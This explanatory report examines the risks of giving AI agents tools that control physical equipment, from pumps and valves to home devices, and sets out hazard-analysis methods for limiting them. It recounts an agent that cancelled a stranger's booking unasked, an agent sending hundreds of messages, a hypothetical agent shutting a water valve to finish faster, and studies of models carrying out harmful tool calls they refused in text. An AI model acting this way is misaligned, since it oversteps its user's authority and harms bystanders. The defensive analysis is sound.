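# Security risks of connecting AI agents to industrial control systems, IoT devices and physical infrastructure

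## How physical equipment is controlled and how an AI agent gets connected to it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Most agents work on documents, code and web pages, but some now have tools that reach operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). OT includes the industrial control systems that run water works, power stations and production lines, and the systems that heat a building or unlock its doors. The security risk is that an attacker may make the agent send a harmful command, or the agent may send one by mistake, and the equipment may simply carry it out.

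Judging that risk requires some knowledge of how equipment gets its commands without an agent. The usual reference is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### From the operator's screen to the pump and back

Suppose a water tank can hold 100 cubic metres and contains 80. Customers draw off 10 cubic metres an hour, and a pump can deliver up to 70 an hour. Pumping in 10 an hour keeps the tank at 80, and any higher flow fills it.

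An operator in a control room some kilometres from a pumping station wants to fill a tank further, so they change the flow on the screen from 10 to 20. That number is a setpoint, the value a controller has to hold. The screen belongs to the supervisory system, or SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to monitor many controllers and send them commands. Its server sends the new setpoint by cable, radio or telephone line to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the station. A PLC is a rugged computer that repeatedly reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the outputs for as long as it has power. This one compares the flow meter's reading with 20 and speeds up the pump because the flow is too low.

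To speed up a pump, a programmable logic controller (PLC) needs a motor drive, which feeds the pump's motor with current of adjustable frequency. Modbus Organization's *An Introduction to Modbus* describes a PLC and a drive that communicate over Modbus, a protocol (a set of rules for messages between devices) that the PLC maker Modicon developed in 1979. The PLC's message contains the drive's address, a code for "write this number", the place in the drive's memory that holds the speed, the new speed, and bits for detecting transmission errors. The drive stores the number and the motor turns faster. With a different code, the PLC can read the drive's memory, for instance to check whether the motor has drawn too much current.

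Measurements travel the other way, from the flow meter and a level sensor to the PLC and then to the SCADA server. The server requests readings from the PLC at a fixed interval, for which NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples. The PLC may adjust the pump many times between requests, but a person or agent using the SCADA screen sees the tank only as it was at the last request. With the pump at full flow, the tank gains one cubic metre a minute, so with a 60-second interval the volume on the screen can be off by a cubic metre. That hardly matters for a tank of this size, but the same delay would matter in a gas line, where pressure can change much faster.

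The operator enters a target value, called a setpoint, and the programmable logic controller (PLC) adjusts the equipment to hold it. A setpoint of 70 reaches the PLC the same way as a setpoint of 20, and the PLC holds it just as steadily unless an engineer has programmed a limit.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges the plant's devices and networks in levels, from machinery at level 0 to business offices at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts existing and possible uses of AI by these levels.

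| Level | What sits there | At the tank | Uses of AI, after CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators (the parts that move or switch things) | Level sensor, flow meter, pump and drive | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA server and operator's screen | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble |
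| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | The historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning and billing | Language models and agents, often on data exported from the plant |

In this picture, language models mostly run in the offices, and the models nearer the machinery are predictive ones that work on sensor readings. But the level at which an agent runs is a poor guide to what it can do. If an agent on an office server at level 4 has a tool for writing setpoints into the SCADA system, it can act at level 2, and the setpoints it writes there can change the speed of a pump two levels down, at level 0. The levels are most useful for tracing how far down each of an agent's tools reaches.

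### Safety systems, and safety as distinct from security

Ordinary control keeps a process where the operator wants it. A safety instrumented system acts only when a measurement passes a fixed limit, and it then brings the equipment to a safe state, meaning one in which the equipment harms nobody. It typically has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, so that it still works when the ordinary controller has failed. For the tank, it could be a second level sensor near the rim that cuts the pump's power regardless of the flow setpoint. Sometimes the safe state requires equipment to keep running, as with a pump that cools a reactor.

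NIST places safety systems mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes, so someone connecting an agent to a modest water works should check whether it has one and, if so, whether it is separate from the rest of the plant. Safety systems used to have no such connection. Some modern designs exchange data with the control system, or combine both functions in a single device from one vendor. The agent may then have a path to the safety system meant to catch its mistakes.

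Here, "safety" means functional safety, which CISA defines as physical safety in a plant whose systems can harm people or property. Cybersecurity concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. A plant can have either one without the other. For example, an authorised operator on an encrypted connection can still overfill the tank, and a mechanical cut-off can prevent an overflow even when an intruder controls the SCADA server.

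Security measures can also interfere with safety. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible for a payroll system, but it is dangerous on a screen that someone needs to use to stop a pump quickly. NIST states that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Office security programmes typically rank confidentiality first, whereas plants put safety first, followed by availability, integrity and then confidentiality.

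### Old equipment, and commands without a sender

Plant equipment usually runs for 10 to 15 years, by NIST's figures, and whole systems sometimes for more than 20, compared with three to five years for office computers. Owners keep it because they have put a great deal of money and testing into it, and replacing it can mean stopping the process. Security updates are also slow, because the vendor and the plant both have to test a patch and the plant has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Some controllers depend on operating systems that no longer receive patches, and some lack the memory or processing power for encryption.

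These protocols are as old as the machines they control. The Modbus message to the tank's drive had a field for the receiver's address but none for the sender's identity, so the drive acts on any well-formed message it receives. NIST writes, "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level," meaning that they never check who is at the other end. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) points out that the engineers who designed this generation of equipment expected it to run in isolation. On an isolated cable, the missing check did little harm because anyone who could send a message could generally also walk up to the motor and switch it off by hand. Plants have since connected those cables to office networks and, in some cases, to the internet.

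Secure versions of these protocols have existed for about two decades. According to Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides*, the secure version of Modbus wraps each message in TLS, the technology that protects web traffic, and uses digital certificates to identify both ends. Few plants use these secure versions. CISA asked owners and operators in five sectors why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Certificates need specialist upkeep, and operators feared that an expired one might cause a critical safety message to be dropped. Some protection messages in electrical systems must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that slow devices could check a signature in that time. An analyst wrote in WaterISAC's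 *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) that because equipment lasts so long, the industry will be working around insecure protocols for decades.

A PLC or drive of this kind cannot distinguish whether a command comes from an operator, an agent or an intruder. Any check on who may send which commands therefore has to happen before they reach the device.

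### Homes and buildings

Large buildings use a smaller version of the same arrangement. A building controller compares room temperature with a setpoint and adjusts the airflow. The same automation system may also run lighting, fire equipment and the badge readers on doors.

A household IoT device (an everyday device with a network connection) usually gets its commands by a longer route. When someone sets a thermostat to 21 degrees in a phone app, the app sends the request over the internet to the manufacturer's cloud service, under the resident's account. The service passes it to a hub in the home, which relays it to the thermostat by short-range radio. The temperature reading comes back the same way. Some products don't use a hub, and some work without the cloud.

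Unlike the message to the tank's drive, this command has an identified sender, because the cloud service checks the account. But one account often covers the heater, the front-door lock and the cameras, so anyone with its credentials can control all of them. A home also has no trained operator. At the water works, somebody on shift may notice the level climbing too fast and call the pumping station, but at home the only person who could notice a problem may be asleep or away for the week.

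### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself only produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and its partner agencies, lists what turns it into an agent: external tools and data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agent interacts with the outside world through tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as read a sensor or change a setting. Ordinary software around the model picks out each request, executes it and returns the result to the model as text.

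Suppose an operator asks an agent to bring the tank to 90 cubic metres. The agent calls a tool that reads the level and gets 80. It calls another tool to set the flow to 20, which adds 10 cubic metres in an hour. An hour later it reads the level again and sets the flow back to 10. If that last call never arrives, the tank keeps filling.

Operators' requests, sensor readings and maintenance notes all reach the model through the same channel. This allows prompt injection, in which the agent treats text in the data as an instruction. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. The same reading can therefore lead to different tool calls at different times.

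Conventional automation has neither feature. A PLC program consists of fixed rules that an engineer can read line by line, and the same inputs in the same state give the same output. Purpose-built learned controllers fall between conventional automation and AI agents. Developers train them for one process, often by reinforcement learning (trial and error), and mostly in a simulation that may not match the real equipment. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that works flawlessly in simulation but may misjudge its grip on the factory floor. A learned controller for the tank would take in levels and flows and put out a pump speed. It could set the wrong speed, for example because of false sensor readings, but text in a maintenance log could not change its behavior, and it could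 not use other tools.

Product descriptions tend to blur these differences. CISA's definitions count even ladder logic, the diagram-like language engineers use to program many PLCs, as a form of AI that does not use machine learning. A buyer who reads "AI-powered control" should ask which of the three the vendor means.

### Routes of connection

The least conspicuous route is an assistant that the vendor has built into the product. Until recently, an engineer who wanted a language model's help copied configuration data into a chat window and copied the answer back. Tatsoft's *How the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Connects AI to Industrial Engineering Tools* describes moving the assistant inside the engineering tool, which makes the copying unnecessary. Tatsoft sells plant software and the article is marketing, but it describes the change accurately enough. Without the copying, a person no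 longer has to look at each answer before using it. CISA warns that some devices now also arrive with AI features that need an internet connection to function, so a plant can acquire both the model and the connection in a routine purchase.

A plant can also connect an AI agent to its existing software through a tool server. The common standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives an AI system a uniform way to find and call another program's functions. Inductive Automation (2025), which makes the SCADA platform Ignition, announced an MCP module for it in September 2025. According to the set-up instructions in the company's *MCP Module Early Access*, the language-model program presents a token, which works like a password, and the administrator configures the permissions.

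An independent open-source server for the same platform, listed on Glama, by default offers only tools that read live values and history. An administrator has to use a start-up option to enable the tools for writing values and running scripts, which can "actuate real equipment", according to its documentation. The quick-start example logs in under the user name "admin", so the read-only limit may be set only in the tool server and not in the account's permissions.

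Home devices do not need such a server on the premises. The resident authorises the agent through their cloud account with the manufacturer, much as they would authorise a new phone, and the agent can then do whatever that authorisation covers.

Most industrial companies that have connected agents on purpose have been cautious. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for a firm that builds industrial control systems, wrote in July 2026 that most deployments are still limited to monitoring and notification: the agent flags a pattern and a person decides what to do. Companies also have to choose where the agent runs. A local machine responds faster and keeps plant data on site, while a cloud service offers more computing power but sends that data outside.

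The fourth route needs no decision by the company. An engineer's laptop often has standing access to SCADA dashboards, maintenance systems and remote-access portals. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* explains that if the engineer installs an agent to tidy files or summarise logs, the agent runs in the engineer's logged-in session and has the same access. The article is an opinion piece and its two scenarios are invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. But the mechanism is hardly in doubt, and Krans and Idzikowski likewise report engineers and operators trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from their employers. A plant manager who has never approved an agent may still have one with access to the pump controls, and it won't be on the list of approved projects.

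## How a wrong command to a machine differs from a wrong booking

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man's AI agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. According to Men's Fitness, the man was Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian technology company. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the language model. The harm was small and the agent had no access to machinery, so the case is a good baseline for comparison with agents that do.

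### The gym case

TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) recounts that Bird asked the agent to book him into a popular morning class. The agent said it had found a way to reserve places weeks before booking normally opened. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It answered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Although Bird had not asked it to remove anyone, the agent wrote, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," and he was now third.

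Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The booking software checked permissions when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled, so the agent could take a stranger off the list but could not put them back. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) reports that the agent said the stranger would have to rejoin at the back, said it was "sorry", and promised to try a dry run before a live call in future. The promise did not change the booking software, which would still have accepted another cancellation.

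Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), published its assessment a day after the ABC report. It said the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. It classed the conduct as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and review their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. In May, ASD's ACSC had given a more technical example of the same fault, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

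The story comes largely from Bird's account and his chat messages. The ABC named neither the gym nor the software supplier, and the supplier would not discuss specific security matters. Information Age reports that many people were sceptical because Bird's employer sells AI products. The place and date come from incident trackers. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) places the gym in Melbourne, and the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the incident to 30 April, more than three months before the news. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually reject this kind of behaviour.

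So the case is poor evidence of how often agents act like this, but it is a believable example of how they do it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found the same pattern of people setting the objective and agents improvising ways to reach it across dozens of recent AI breaches.

### The same conduct with a valve

The tank from the previous section holds 80 cubic metres of water out of a possible 100. Suppose a motorised valve on its outlet lets 10 cubic metres an hour through to customers. An operator asks an agent to fill the tank to 90 cubic metres and, to save electricity, tells it to keep the pump's flow at or below 20 cubic metres an hour. At that flow the job takes an hour. The operator asks whether it can go faster. The agent finds that it can also command the outlet valve, and closes it as a test. The tank now gains 20 cubic metres an hour instead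 of 10 and will reach 90 in half the time, but the customers have no water.

The gym's booking software accepted the agent's request because it lacked a check that it should have had. A wrong command could be accepted at the water works without anyone having made a similar mistake, because much plant equipment never checks who sends a command.

A single command can reopen the valve, but it can't undo any damage caused by closing it. A valve that closes quickly on a long pipe sends a pressure surge through the water, which can crack the pipe. Dirty groundwater can also seep in through leaks while the pressure is low. At the gym, nearly all the damage was one missing entry in a list. The agent lacked permission to restore it, but an administrator could probably have done so.

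An administrator would also have had days to do it, because the class was later in the week. The useful measure here is time to harm, which is the time between a wrong command and damage or injury if nothing intervenes. At the tank, customers may lose pressure within minutes, and the water reaches the rim after an hour if the pump stays at 20. Other equipment allows much less time, such as a robot arm, which can hit someone in under a second.

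In both cases the agent's shortcut harms someone other than the user. The stranger at the gym lost a place in a queue. The people downstream of the valve may include a technician working on the pipe or a fire crew at a hydrant. None of them chose to use the agent, and they have no way of knowing it is there.

The booking agent also has more reliable information than the agent at the tank. A waiting list exists only in the booking database, so if the database lists Bird third, he is third. The agent at the tank relies on a sensor reading of the water that may be up to a minute old, and the sensor may be stuck. The valve may have jammed half open while its status reads "closed". CISA recommends training plant staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including human senses and vibration, temperature and voltage readings. An operator who doubts a reading can send someone to look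 at the valve, but the agent has only the readings its tools supply.

Bird could have shut down the gym agent after the first booking without doing any harm, because the waiting list would have stayed as it was. If the operator shuts down the water system's agent just after it closes the valve, the valve stays closed, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. Stopping the pump as well prevents the overflow but leaves the customers without water. For a shutdown to be safe, someone has to work out beforehand what state the equipment should be left in.

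Shops and booking sites often allow for mistakes with a confirmation page, a cancellation period or a refund. The gym's software evidently had no effective safeguard like this on the route the agent used. Some control screens require an operator to confirm before a valve moves, but an agent that writes values through a tool server may bypass that screen. Spilled water also can't be reversed the way a payment can. Even the dry run that the gym agent promised would be hard to carry out at the tank, because unless engineers have built a simulation, the only way to find out whether the valve responds correctly is to move it.

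Finally, one action can set off others. Removing one person from the waiting list only moved everybody behind them up a place, but closing the valve lowers the pressure in a district, which may cause other pumps to speed up and alarms to go off in the control room. CISA lists cascading failure among the risks of relying on AI decisions in a plant, because the AI couples actions more tightly. If a second agent manages the other pumps, it may follow its instructions exactly when it responds to the pressure drop and still make matters worse.

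### From advising to executing

In a plant, moving an AI agent from giving advice to executing commands is a large step, because wrong advice does no physical harm until somebody acts on it.

If the agent at the tank could only advise, it would write that closing the outlet valve brings the tank to 90 in half the time. This is correct, but an operator would still reject the advice because they know who the pipe supplies. They might also know that a crew is repairing the main today, which no sensor records. If the agent has a tool that controls the valve, the same advice becomes a tool call that reaches the equipment without review by anyone who has that knowledge.

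A language model's output usually sounds reasonable even when it is wrong. ASD's ACSC explains that developers typically train these models to produce output resembling material that people rate highly, not to detect when they lack the information to answer. A sceptical reader can ask where a number came from, but a PLC can't tell whether the model calculated a flow setpoint of 20 from the readings or guessed it, because it receives the same value either way.

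Suppose an agent produces 50 commands a day, one in a hundred is wrong, and an operator who reviews them catches nine out of ten errors. One wrong command then reaches the equipment every 20 days on average. Without the review, one does so every two days. An error rate that is tolerable when an agent only recommends commands may therefore be far too high when it executes them.

The nine out of ten is generous, though, and advice has its own risks. CISA warns that false information from an AI system can lead decision makers into unsafe operating conditions, and that staff who rely heavily on AI may overlook problems the AI fails to detect. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. A person who approves everything on the screen adds little protection, but while the agent only advises, someone can still refuse. CISA says that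 when AI systems directly influence control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

A plant might try the agent as an adviser first and give it control if its advice is good. This is a sensible way to learn whether the agent understands the process, but good behaviour in text is weak evidence of good behaviour with tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what six language models wrote with the tool calls they made. Every model sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call, and 219 such cases remained under system prompts that stressed safety. Runtime governance contracts reduced information leaks but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

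Those results date from February 2026, and models have changed a lot since. But *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), published in October, reached a similar conclusion with 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls, and in some cases the two differed on as many as 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was selecting an action. Finding out how an agent will operate a valve therefore requires testing it with one, preferably in simulation.

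### Harmless lamps and dangerous records

Although physical actions have looked worse than digital ones on nearly every point so far, some digital actions need stricter controls than some physical ones. An agent that deletes the note of a patient's penicillin allergy while tidying a hospital's files could do more harm than one that switches off a lamp in an office.

| | Office lamp switched off | Allergy note deleted |
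|---|---|---|
| Can the act be undone? | Yes, with the same switch | Yes, if there is a backup and somebody notices in time |
| Time to harm | No harm to speak of | Until the next prescription, which may be minutes or years away |
| Who bears the harm? | Whoever is in the room, slightly | The patient, possibly with their life |
| Is the true state visible? | Yes, at a glance | No, a missing note can look like "no allergies" |
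| Is stopping the agent harmless? | Yes | Yes, but the note stays deleted |
| Is there a confirmation step? | No, and none is needed | Only if the software's designers included one |
| Does it set off other acts? | No | Yes, doctors and pharmacists rely on the record |

Although the lamp is a physical device, a wrong command to it resembles the wrong gym booking, and is if anything milder, because anyone can switch the lamp back on. An error in the digital allergy note is more like a wrong command to the valve, because it can physically injure someone and restoring a backup doesn't undo the injury. Years may pass before the error causes harm, and somebody could correct the record in that time, but nobody has a reason to check it. A long delay helps only if something draws attention to the error before the harm occurs.

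The harm from a wrong action depends on what the affected object is used for, whether it is a device or a record. If an agent switches off a lamp above a steep staircase, somebody could fall and break a hip, and switching the lamp back on would not undo the injury. Deleting a note from a patient's file is a nuisance if the note recorded the preferred spelling of their name.

Irreversibility alone doesn't make an act dangerous either. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his messages. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Nobody can take back messages that people have already read, but these mostly caused annoyance.

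Engineered protection can make a wrong command to a plant less dangerous than one to a badly written website. If the tank has a safety cut-off near the rim, it does not overflow when the agent closes the valve. The gym's booking system had no comparable protection, so one unauthorised request was enough to cause harm. A physical connection is therefore not always more dangerous than a digital one.

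But protection covers only the events its designers anticipated. The cut-off reacts to a full tank but does nothing about the customers' missing water, because it detects nothing wrong at the tank. Protection may also be out of service for maintenance, and when it works, it often shuts something down, which is itself disruptive. Someone connecting an agent can rely on a protective device only against the harm it prevents, and only after confirming that the agent cannot change the device's settings.

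### Which properties carry the difference

A wrong command to a machine differs from a wrong booking in how badly it can hurt someone, whether the harm can be undone, and whether anybody can step in before it happens. An act is dangerous when the harm is severe and irreversible and nobody can prevent it in time. The 500 messages could not be taken back, but they did little harm. A slowly overfilling tank can do serious damage, but an operator who sees it in time can stop the pump.

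Several of the other points matter because they affect the chance to step in. Poor sensor readings hide the problem, so nobody uses the time available to intervene. If stopping the agent leaves the equipment in a dangerous state, a quick reaction may not help. Confirmation steps and protective devices give another chance to catch the error. Chains of effects increase the harm and can move it to a place where nobody is watching. Who bears the harm also matters because people who never agreed to the use of the agent cannot accept its risks for themselves, and they can rarely notice or correct its mistakes.

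ASD's ACSC similarly recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It lists deleting critical records and resetting systems as serious errors that call for human review, and it does not exempt purely digital actions. But its guidance is about bringing agents into IT environments. Plant equipment needs at least two more criteria: how quickly an action could cause harm, and what state the equipment is left in when the agent stops.

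Machines do worse on these properties on average because a physical process continues after the command, with or without the software that started it, and restoring the earlier setting does not restore what the process has spilled, burned or crushed. This is easy to overlook when an agent's tool list shows "close valve" and "open valve" as opposites. The gym's software also had opposite commands, for leaving and joining a waiting list, but only one of them worked on another person's behalf.

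## Working out which commands could cause harm

Before anyone can limit what an agent sends to a machine, they need a list of the commands it could send and a way to pick out the dangerous ones. The list should cover every command that the agent's tools and account permit, even those its users don't plan to ask for.

Suppose the agent at the tank has three tools that change something. It can set the pump's flow anywhere from 0 to 70 cubic metres an hour, open or close the outlet valve, and hide minor alarms from the operator's screen so that the important ones stand out. The list of commands to analyse should include the alarm tool because it changes what the operator can see, even though it moves no machinery. If the agent's account also lets it run scripts on the SCADA server, nobody can list every command it could send, so the plant should remove that permission before analysing anything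 else.

None of these commands is dangerous in every situation. A flow of 70 is right when the tank is nearly empty and a fire crew is drawing water, but wrong when the tank is nearly full. Engineers therefore have to examine each command along with the conditions under which the agent might send it.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for working out which commands could cause harm. It was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and engineers use it in aviation and other high-risk fields. The standard text is the *STPA Handbook* by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018). Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. For each control action in the diagram, they ask when it would cause a hazard.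 Finally, they work out how that could happen.

For the tank, the losses are injury, flood damage and customers without water. The hazards are an overflowing tank and a supply pipe without pressure. In the diagram, the operator is above the agent, which is above the SCADA server and the PLC, with the pump and valve at the bottom. The operator and the agent can both set the flow, which is a problem because each may assume that the other is watching the level.

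A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The following examples show all four at the tank, with customers drawing 10 cubic metres an hour.

| Kind | What the agent does | Condition that makes it unsafe | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
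| Not given | Leaves the pump off after a repair | The tank holds 80 | 8 hours until the tank is empty |
| Given wrongly | Sets the flow to 70 | The tank holds 95 | 5 minutes until it overflows |
| Wrong time or order | Closes the outlet valve before slowing the pump | The tank holds 80 and the flow is 70 | About 17 minutes until it overflows; customers lose pressure sooner |
| Kept up too long | Leaves the flow at 20 after the tank reaches 90 | No one else changes the flow | 1 hour until it overflows |
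| Stopped too soon | Ends a fill at 82 instead of 90 | The pump will then be off for eight and a half hours | About 8 hours until the tank is empty |

A setpoint fits the last kind a little awkwardly, because the agent sends it once and the PLC holds it until another arrives. Analysts can treat the high flow as one action that lasts too long, or the return to 10 as a separate command that comes too late. Leveson and Thomas point out that either choice uncovers the same problems.

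An agent can cause harm by failing to send a command, such as one to restart a pump. Software that refuses dangerous commands can't supply a missing one, so the plant needs something else to restart the pump, such as a PLC program that acts when the liquid level is low.

Each finding should name the controller, the kind of error, the command, the condition and the hazard, as in "The agent sets the flow to 70 when the tank holds 95, which can lead to an overflow." The condition has to be the true state of the tank, not what the agent believes. A mistaken belief that the tank is half empty is a cause, and analysts look for causes in the final step, including false readings, flawed decisions and attackers. Stating the true condition lets engineers turn the finding into a rule that the agent must not set the flow to 70 when the tank holds 95. They would then have to choose the level at which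 the rule starts to apply.

STPA also requires analysts to assume the worst case, so they must keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail or be unsuited to the situation. For example, it is still unsafe for the agent to send 70 to a nearly full tank, even if the tank has a level trip, which is a safety cut-off near the rim.

According to the *STPA Handbook*, the list of four kinds of error is provably complete. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses six questions about whether an action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early, but these are finer divisions of the same four kinds. The completeness applies only to the kinds of error, and no checklist can guarantee that someone will remember the crew repairing the main, so the analysis needs people who run the plant as well as people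 who built the agent.

Working out which commands could cause harm takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system whose 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios for how they might arise. Removing tools the agent does not need reduces both the risk and the amount of analysis required.

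### What a HAZOP adds

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the equipment, whereas STPA starts from the controller and its commands. In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, level and pressure. For each combination that could happen, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

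For the pipe below the tank, "less pressure" means that dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks. For "reverse flow", analysts check whether water can run back through a stopped pump. Someone who started from the agent's tool list might miss both hazards, because the tool names don't describe them. Analysts use the HAZOP to identify physical consequences and STPA to find which commands could cause them.

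Many industrial plants already have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is a good place to start. Ed Marszal of Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes a way to reuse one for security. The team reviews every scenario and asks whether an attacker could deliberately produce the cause and defeat every safeguard over a network. If the cause is a control loop and the only safeguards are an alarm with an adjustable limit and a trip with a remote bypass, an attacker can produce the whole scenario. A spring-loaded relief valve would prevent this because nobody can disable it remotely. Marszal co-wrote the book on this method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but asking the question takes little effort.

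An agent can expose some scenarios to hacking that otherwise would not be. Marszal's example of a scenario that nobody can hack is an operator adding two bags of a reactant instead of three. But if the operator gets the number of bags from an agent, someone who manipulates the agent can cause that mistake. For each human error in the study, the team should therefore also ask whether an agent advises the person who could make it.

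Marszal also warns that in the wrong hands a HAZOP is practically an instruction manual for destroying the plant. A company that lets an agent search its document archive should leave its HAZOPs out.

### STPA applied to language-model agents

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, for agents. ASD's ACSC argues that the risks often come from interactions between models, people, tools and hardware, so inspecting each part separately is not enough. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, adds that AI models learn from data and take in raw, complex inputs, so they can be attacked in ways that traditional control software cannot.

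The most detailed example comes from *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which adapts STPA to an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using separate tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. The harm comes from combining tools that each work correctly.

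The researchers asked what the user and the other attendees value, used those values to identify possible losses, and derived two rules. An email must not contain details that are private to anyone but its recipient, and the agent must notify every attendee after each change. Software outside the agent would check every tool call against the rules. It would block some sequences, require others, allow harmless ones without asking, and refer doubtful ones to the user.

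Doshi and colleagues tested this by using a computer to search a formal model of the system for sequences that broke the rules. Without the rules, the search quickly found leaks of private data. With them, it found none within the length of sequence it examined, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test covered only the model, and the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent. The result also depends on correct labels for which data are private.

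In the tank example, a wrong sensor reading is the equivalent of a wrong label. A rule against pumping 70 into a nearly full tank does not help if the sensor is stuck at 60. A required sequence is also harder to enforce on machinery. Software can require the agent to send a notice after every calendar change, but if the agent stops responding halfway through filling a tank, something else has to reset the flow. The researchers think safety-critical settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

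*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a similar approach at Amazon Robotics, in which engineers use STPA to derive a safety supervisor for AI-driven robots. Negri argues that classical machine-safety standards assume designers can fully specify a machine's behaviour in advance, which they cannot do for these robots. The design was still in development in March 2026.

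Other researchers have applied STPA to the most advanced AI systems in general. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA identified causes of hazards that less structured methods may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards always match the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. For a plant, this means repeating the analysis when the vendor replaces the model, even if the tools stay the same. These studies are evidence that STPA helps people find hazards, but it is too early to tell whether plants that use it have fewer accidents with agents.

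Analysts with 320 scenarios to write will be tempted to use a language model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models were effective at working through the checklist systematically. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in it. For instance, the tool might email a report with unresolved errors, or somebody might tamper with the system description to steer the results. A language model can usefully propose entries for the tank's list, but an engineer should decide which ones to strike out, and the agent under analysis should have no part in the work.

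### Calculating time to harm

The tank's time to overflow is its free space divided by the net inflow. If the pump delivers 70 cubic metres an hour and customers draw 10, the net inflow is 60 cubic metres an hour, or one a minute. The tank overflows in 20 minutes if it starts at 80 cubic metres, and in 5 if it starts at 95. The agent sends the same command in both cases, so analysts have to work out the time to harm for each command in each condition.

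The operator has less than the full five minutes to respond. If the SCADA server polls the sensor once a minute, an alarm set at 95 may not appear until the tank holds 96, which leaves four minutes. In that time the operator has to notice the alarm, understand it and stop the pump. If the stop command fails, they cannot drive several kilometres to the pumping station before the tank overflows.

Setting the alarm lower gives more time, but it must not go off during normal work. An alarm at 85 would sound every time the agent filled the tank to 90, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. An alarm at 91 stays silent during a normal fill and leaves at least eight minutes at full flow. Limiting the flow helps more. If the pump cannot exceed 20, the net inflow is 10, and the tank takes half an hour to overflow from 95 and two hours from 80.

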